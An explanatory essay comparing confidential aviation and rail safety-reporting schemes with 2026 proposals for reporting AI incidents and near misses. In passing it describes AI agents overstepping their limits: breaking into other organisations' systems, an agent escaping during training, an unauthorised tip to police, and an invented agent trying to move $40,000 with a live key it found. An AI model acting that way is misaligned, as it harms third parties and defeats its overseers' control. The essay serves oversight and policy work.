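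An AI channel would face the same competition from developers' internal systems, but it could spread lessons between rival developers, which no internal system can do. NASA's channel lacked this advantage because the veterans' hospitals all had the same owner, which could spread lessons between them without NASA's help.

| Copy | Kept from aviation | Changed | Dropped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
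| C3RS | NASA as recipient, removal of identities, waiver of penalties | Reports go back to the reporter's railroad, and the employer also promises not to punish | Access for everyone in the industry | Fewer derailments at some sites, but few railroads joined |
| CIRAS | Outside recipient, removal of identities, published lessons | Member companies pay and answer individual reports | The regulator's waiver | It spread across British rail and into other transport |
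| Patient Safety Reporting System | NASA as recipient, voluntary reports, removal of identities | A single employer paid for it and ran an internal system beside it | The regulator's waiver | It closed |

### Do these systems prevent accidents?

There is good evidence that confidential reports lead people to fix hazards. In 2023, for example, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while waiting. According to NASA, the FAA expected to correct the charts by October. The correction was worth making because a pilot and a controller using different charts could expect the aircraft to turn in opposite directions, but nobody can know whether the error would have caused a crash.

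Showing that a reporting system has lowered an accident rate is much harder. Every American pilot could use ASRS from the day it opened, so there was no comparison group. The crash of TWA 514 also led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. The device and ASRS arrived within about two years of each other, and both could prevent a repeat of that accident. Better simulators, crew training and collision warnings came later, so accident statistics alone cannot isolate the effect of ASRS.

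Rare accidents are also a poor measure of whether a reporting system works. Suppose a country expects four fatal crashes in a decade, and a new reporting system halves the expected number to two in the next. If crashes happen independently, there is still about a 27 per cent chance that the second decade will have at least as many as the first. An evaluator could then conclude that a system that had halved the risk had failed. Minor derailments are common enough to avoid much of this problem, which is why the railroad studies could measure results.

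A reporting system can even make the record look worse. At Site 1, recorded incidents in the category that mainly covers damaged switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month once the railroad began tracking them properly, probably because similar damage had previously gone unrecorded.

The case for these systems rests mostly on the hazards people have fixed. Site 1 offers fairly good evidence of fewer minor accidents, and Site 2 offers some more. Nobody has shown that such a system reduces disasters, though that would be very hard to show even if true.

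The effects of a reporting channel would be even harder to study in AI, because developers change their models and software every few months. The channel's founders could improve the evidence by choosing what to measure before they start and opening the channel at different developers on different dates. For example, automatic tests could count how often restarted training runs lose their network restrictions. If these failures fell first at the developers that joined first, it would be reasonable to think the channel had contributed.

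### The conditions that seem to matter

These cases are too few to prove which conditions a reporting system needs, but they do give some clues.

**A shared professional identity.** Train drivers and pilots learn a common set of rules and can recognise one another's mistakes. AI developers employ researchers, software engineers and security specialists, who have no common licence or training. Many know one another and have worked for more than one developer, which may create some loyalty beyond the company. Doctors and nurses have a far stronger professional identity than AI workers, yet NASA's hospital system still closed, so a shared identity is helpful at most.

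Unions sign every C3RS agreement, and at the three more successful sites they helped carry out the fixes. Unions also backed CIRAS from the start. AI developers have almost no unions, and elected staff representatives would be a weaker substitute.

C3RS needed federal waivers because the law would otherwise have required railroads to punish drivers who reported certain violations. CIRAS did not need waivers because it kept reporters' names from the companies. For AI engineers, the employer's penalties matter more than a regulator's, and trust can suffer quickly when an employer punishes a reporter anyway, as happened at Site 4.

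**Many similar operations.** A lesson is more useful if other people can apply it in similar operations. There may be only five frontier developers, but they run many training jobs on similar equipment, and thousands of other businesses use their agents. AI therefore meets this condition better than expected from the number of developers.

CIRAS passes the company's answer on to each reporter. C3RS often failed to tell workers what had changed, and some of them told Ranney and colleagues that without this feedback they weren't sure their reports mattered. At Site 4, 23 per cent of those unwilling to report said they did not expect reporting to change anything. An AI channel with enough staff could reply to every reporter from its first day, whatever the law says.

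The railroad studies suggest adding time to the list. The first C3RS trials ran for five years each, while most of the one-year freight trial was spent trying to overcome distrust. Staff turnover made things worse, because new workers had not heard of C3RS and new managers had not promised to support it. One railroad left the system after its senior managers changed. People at AI developers also change jobs often, so new staff would continually need to be told about a reporting channel, and a one-year trial would probably end before many of them had decided to trust it.

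## Checking the 2026 AI proposals against the aviation model

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a reporting system for AI incidents and named ASRS as a model. In October three federal agencies asked developers to share incidents and near misses with the government, and a White House task force began designing a reporting process of its own. All of these plans rely on companies to report. Nothing published by early December would let an engineer at an AI developer report through any of them without going through her employer.

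### What SAFE would ask of its members

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, promotes open AI models and security tools. On 4 August, about a week after it formed, the alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

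ASRS does not accept accident reports, although the foundation's announcement describes it as a system "designed to analyze and respond to flight accidents". Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, seems to think of it in the same way. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, he compares an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. But flight recorders are used by accident investigators, while ASRS relies on people's own accounts. SAFE would collect machine records from organisations, so it is more like an accident investigation than like ASRS, the system it cites.

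Under the draft, members would report any case in which an AI system:

- gets into or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information; or
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Under the draft, companies would also report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying it thought the target was simulated, so the draft would cover the case in which Anthropic's test machines were mistakenly connected to the live internet.

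Members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, a record of its steps, its calls to outside tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Cybersecurity Dive and Axios together give the deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first, confidential report |
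| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

The first two deadlines are meant to help victims, and ASRS has nothing like them. They would be a clear improvement on the 84 days that Services Australia waited to hear from OpenAI. The 30-day deadline fits less well with the promise of confidentiality. A company that reports in confidence may have to publish its own account within a month, which no pilot has to do.

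SAFE would analyse incidents for recurring failures and recommend controls. It might also publish tests, detection rules and sample settings for others to reuse. These could be more useful than a newsletter, because a developer could run a test on its own systems the same day.

The Linux Foundation promises neutral governance, with representatives from across the industry and no single company in control. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". But TinyFish (2026), a technology company that compared the two systems, points out that reports would go to the alliance rather than an outside body. The drafters had listed de-identification as a principle but had not yet put it into practice.

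SAFE does not appear to have started taking reports. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the draft as open for comment, and no adopted version seems to have followed by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and neither appears to have joined since. If SAFE opened with that membership, it would include Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, but not OpenAI.

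### The federal definitions

The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and NIST's AI centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents intended to work on long tasks with little human supervision.

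An article in the National Law Review explains two terms that the practices introduce. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in control. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

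"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If someone hides a command in a web page and an agent follows it, the agencies do not count the result as a control incident. Their examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical machinery. As Hoefer notes, an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the definition is much broader than California's.

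The federal definition also differs from SAFE's. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably be a control incident under the federal definition, because the model contacted an outsider without permission, but it would probably fall outside SAFE's main list, because the model used a form open to anyone. If a company tells an agent to attack a target that both believe is simulated, and the target turns out to be real, SAFE would require a report. The federal definition may not apply, because the agent has arguably followed its instructions. Using both definitions would leave fewer gaps than using either alone.

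The near-miss definition comes closer to what ASRS collects than any existing AI law does. But it still requires an event, so it leaves out hazards such as a team too tired to check its test settings.

Companies are supposed to share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA after making any reports the law requires. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA, the last practice calls for telling the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

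Some of the advice concerns hazards specific to AI, which a reporting channel could help developers learn about. For example, after an incident in training, a developer should recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. A developer that got this wrong might not know for months, and other developers would benefit from hearing how it happened.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority. Under these definitions, ASRS is a form of information sharing. The October practices also call for information sharing, but the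 company would send its lessons to the government much as it would send a formal notice, and one of the two recipients is an intelligence agency.

The agencies offer nothing in return. The National Law Review notes that the document does not address privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court. It also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A company that candidly describes a near miss could therefore be creating evidence that it fell below the benchmark. Hoefer makes a similar point about reports that show what engineers knew and when.

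According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and to examine the reporting and information sharing that AI incidents require. Its road map sets no deadlines.

### The White House process

The Trump administration was late to address incident reporting. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) said in September that the administration's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models caused before release.

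A month later its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers they had to report incidents and repair the damage, calling this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios, found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish companies that did not report.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. At the same meeting, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a further warning from the task force that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

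Its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he describes incident reporting as a central priority and says the task force is considering making it mandatory. He also says Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". The FAA's role as an enforcer kept pilots from reporting to it, though enforcement may be a reasonable aim for a regulator.

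According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the task force's leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. A developer's lawyer would have to assume that Ferguson could see anything the developer sent to the task force.

In November the task force began to offer relief as well as make threats, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that it urged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, relaying a Bloomberg report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, writes that the task force asked agencies to limit liability for 12 months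 so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

Geller's version would help a company in Hugging Face's position, and Bloomberg's version might also help a company in OpenAI's position. That would be a considerable change from September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI developers (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). In both versions, the task force only made a recommendation to agencies, and a victim could still sue.

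Michael told the task force on 12 November that he had made progress on national standards for developers' reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. No rules had appeared by 3 December, when officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls, but none for a reporting process. The task force's 120 days end in the first half of February 2027, so its recommendations may settle the reporting rules then.

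Congress could overtake it with new legislation. A Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. Anthropic has also circulated a bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would make the largest developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would protect whistleblowers, but it would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Both bills put the duty to report on companies.

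### How the proposals score

The ratings below compare the proposals with ASRS and CHIRP as they work today. "Partly" means that a proposal includes part of the feature or promises it without giving details.

| Feature | ASRS | CHIRP | SAFE draft | Federal practices | White House process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals can report | Yes | Yes | Partly: independent researchers may take part, but member companies report their own incidents | No | No sign of it |
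| Independent operator | Yes, NASA | Yes, a charity | Partly: neutral governance promised, but the alliance receives the reports | Partly: NIST does not regulate, but the NSA also receives the reports | No |
| De-identification | Yes | Yes | Partly: a principle without a procedure | No sign of it | Undecided |
| Protection for the person reporting | Yes, from the FAA | Partly, through secrecy, consent and some employment law | No | No | Perhaps for companies; none announced for employees |
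| Public lessons | Yes | Yes | Partly: may publish tests and recommendations | Partly: companies decide what to publish | Undecided |

SAFE fits the aviation model best of the three proposals, and some of its weaknesses would be easier to fix than others. A confidential reporting scheme can work under industry ownership, as CIRAS does on British railways, so SAFE could add a separate desk for individuals' reports without changing its owners. Protecting the people who used that desk would be harder, because the alliance would have to persuade its members to give up the right to punish people for what they report.

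The agencies could improve the federal practices most easily by adding a sentence. They already advise companies to set up channels for incoming reports. They could also ask every developer to let its staff report near misses to an outside body, and to promise in writing not to retaliate against those who do.

The White House process is the hardest to rate because so little of it exists. Its rating could improve if Michael chose an agency with no enforcement role to receive reports.

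### One near miss on each route

In this invented case, a developer is testing an agent that repairs billing software. The agent is supposed to use a mock payment service, but the service crashes. The agent finds a live payment key in a settings file and tries to send $40,000 of the company's money to a real supplier. The payment fails because the key expired the night before.

The engineer running the test had put the key there herself. Official test keys take ten days to arrive, and her manager wanted results that week. She knows of three other teams that do the same thing.

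With **a channel like ASRS or CHIRP**, she files a report from home that evening. An analyst calls her, asks why a live key was in the file, and hears about the ten-day wait and the other teams. The channel can then warn every developer to search its test settings for live keys, and to check whether people are using them because test keys take too long to arrive. With her consent, staff at a channel like CHIRP could also ask her company to supply test keys faster.

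**SAFE.** The company must first notice the refused payment, which is one line in a very long log. If a monitor flags it, the incident team must decide whether it is a near miss that members have to report. If the team decides it is, the company sends SAFE the prompts, the agent's steps and the credential records. These show that the agent used a live key, and perhaps whose key it was, but not why the key was there. The company might add that an employee made an error and that it has removed the key.

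SAFE's analysts could still usefully recommend scanning for live keys. But they would have no reason to suspect the ten-day wait and nobody to call who could tell them about it. The engineer might not volunteer it to her employer either. If she expects the evidence to identify her, she may delete the key before anyone looks.

**The federal practices.** The event fits the definition of a near miss well, since the agencies give unauthorised payments as an example. The practices also call for people to verify key facts, so someone may interview the engineer and hear the whole story. Her account is most likely to be left out at the next step, when the company decides what to share with NIST. The National Law Review's contributors advise companies, where appropriate, to run such investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve privilege. If the company gave NIST the notes of her interview,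 it could lose that protection. It would be safer to send only a description of what the agent did or, since sharing is voluntary, nothing.

**The White House process.** Clayton has talked mostly about harm to others, such as agents that break into websites, so a failed payment from the company's own account may not count. If it does, the company will be reporting to officials who might want to punish it, and will probably say as little as it can. The engineer could go to the government herself, but only as a whistleblower, and she is unlikely to be protected for reporting a mistake that hurt nobody.

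If the mock service had never crashed and the agent had never looked for a key, the live key would still be in the file and three other teams would still be taking the same risk. A company would have no incident or near miss to report, but ASRS would accept a report of an equivalent hazard from a pilot.

### No public body at the centre

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, accepts the comparison with ASRS but objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Writing for CircleID, he says the proposal gives no role to any international public institution. He worries that companies close to the main AI markets will decide what counts as an incident and what evidence matters, leaving everyone else to accept their choices.

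His warning comes from the history of the internet's address system. In 1998 the US government published plans that led to a private body, ICANN, managing the system. Governments and users elsewhere then argued over its legitimacy for almost two decades, until the United States gave up its special role in 2016. Accascina thinks private leadership was sensible, but that leaving international participation until later was a mistake. He wants public bodies to help design SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons, but not to have a veto or access to confidential reports. His candidates include the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

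Such bodies could help lessons reach countries with no large AI developer. They would do less for an engineer who fears her employer, because someone else would read her report.

Accascina's argument about publication is stronger. Anyone can read CALLBACK, while SAFE might keep some lessons among its members. People outside would then go on making mistakes that the members already understood, and those mistakes could harm the members' own systems. He would make publication the default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company concerned could correct errors and point out risks, but it should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

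### Reporting without immunity

SAFE offers members no legal protection. TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a victim's lawyer could demand the records a member had preserved for SAFE. It expects companies to act with that risk in mind.

The drafters are counting on companies to report anyway. Security teams have exchanged information about attackers for years, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". Supporters also think existing methods do not fit AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when an agent uses access it should not have reached, there may be no flaw to patch or publish in a catalogue. He expects near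 misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody outside the company would otherwise hear of them.

Krell is probably right about near misses, but security teams do have some legal protection when they share information. CNA reports that sharing threat information depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The act also shields companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its terms. It was due to expire in December 2026, so the sharing culture that SAFE relies on could soon have less legal support.

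A developer that tells SAFE its agent broke into a bank also has to admit that its own product did the damage, whereas a bank that warns others about a server that attacked it is reporting as a victim. Companies that mainly use agents, or sell security tools, may be happy to join because they expect to receive more warnings than they send. That would explain the lack of pushback in August, which is weak evidence that developers would report their worst failures.

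### Companies that say nothing

Neither SAFE nor the federal practices can do much about a developer that does not disclose incidents. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, cites ROME, an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall detected it escaping during training, and the team at first took this for an ordinary security problem. The developers eventually mentioned the episode in a long technical paper, and Flores says months passed before the press noticed.

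AI customers might give a voluntary exchange some leverage over developers. If large businesses refused to buy agents from developers outside SAFE, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a reason to join. The alliance includes enough companies that buy or supply AI to make this possible, though there is no sign that any of them has made membership a condition of purchase.

The White House accord may offer a better opportunity, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggests in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance. If the auditors could also compare a developer's logs with the incidents it had reported, failing to report an incident would be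 riskier. They might well find the refused $40,000 payment that way, but they would probably learn about the ten-day wait for test keys only from an engineer who felt safe telling them.
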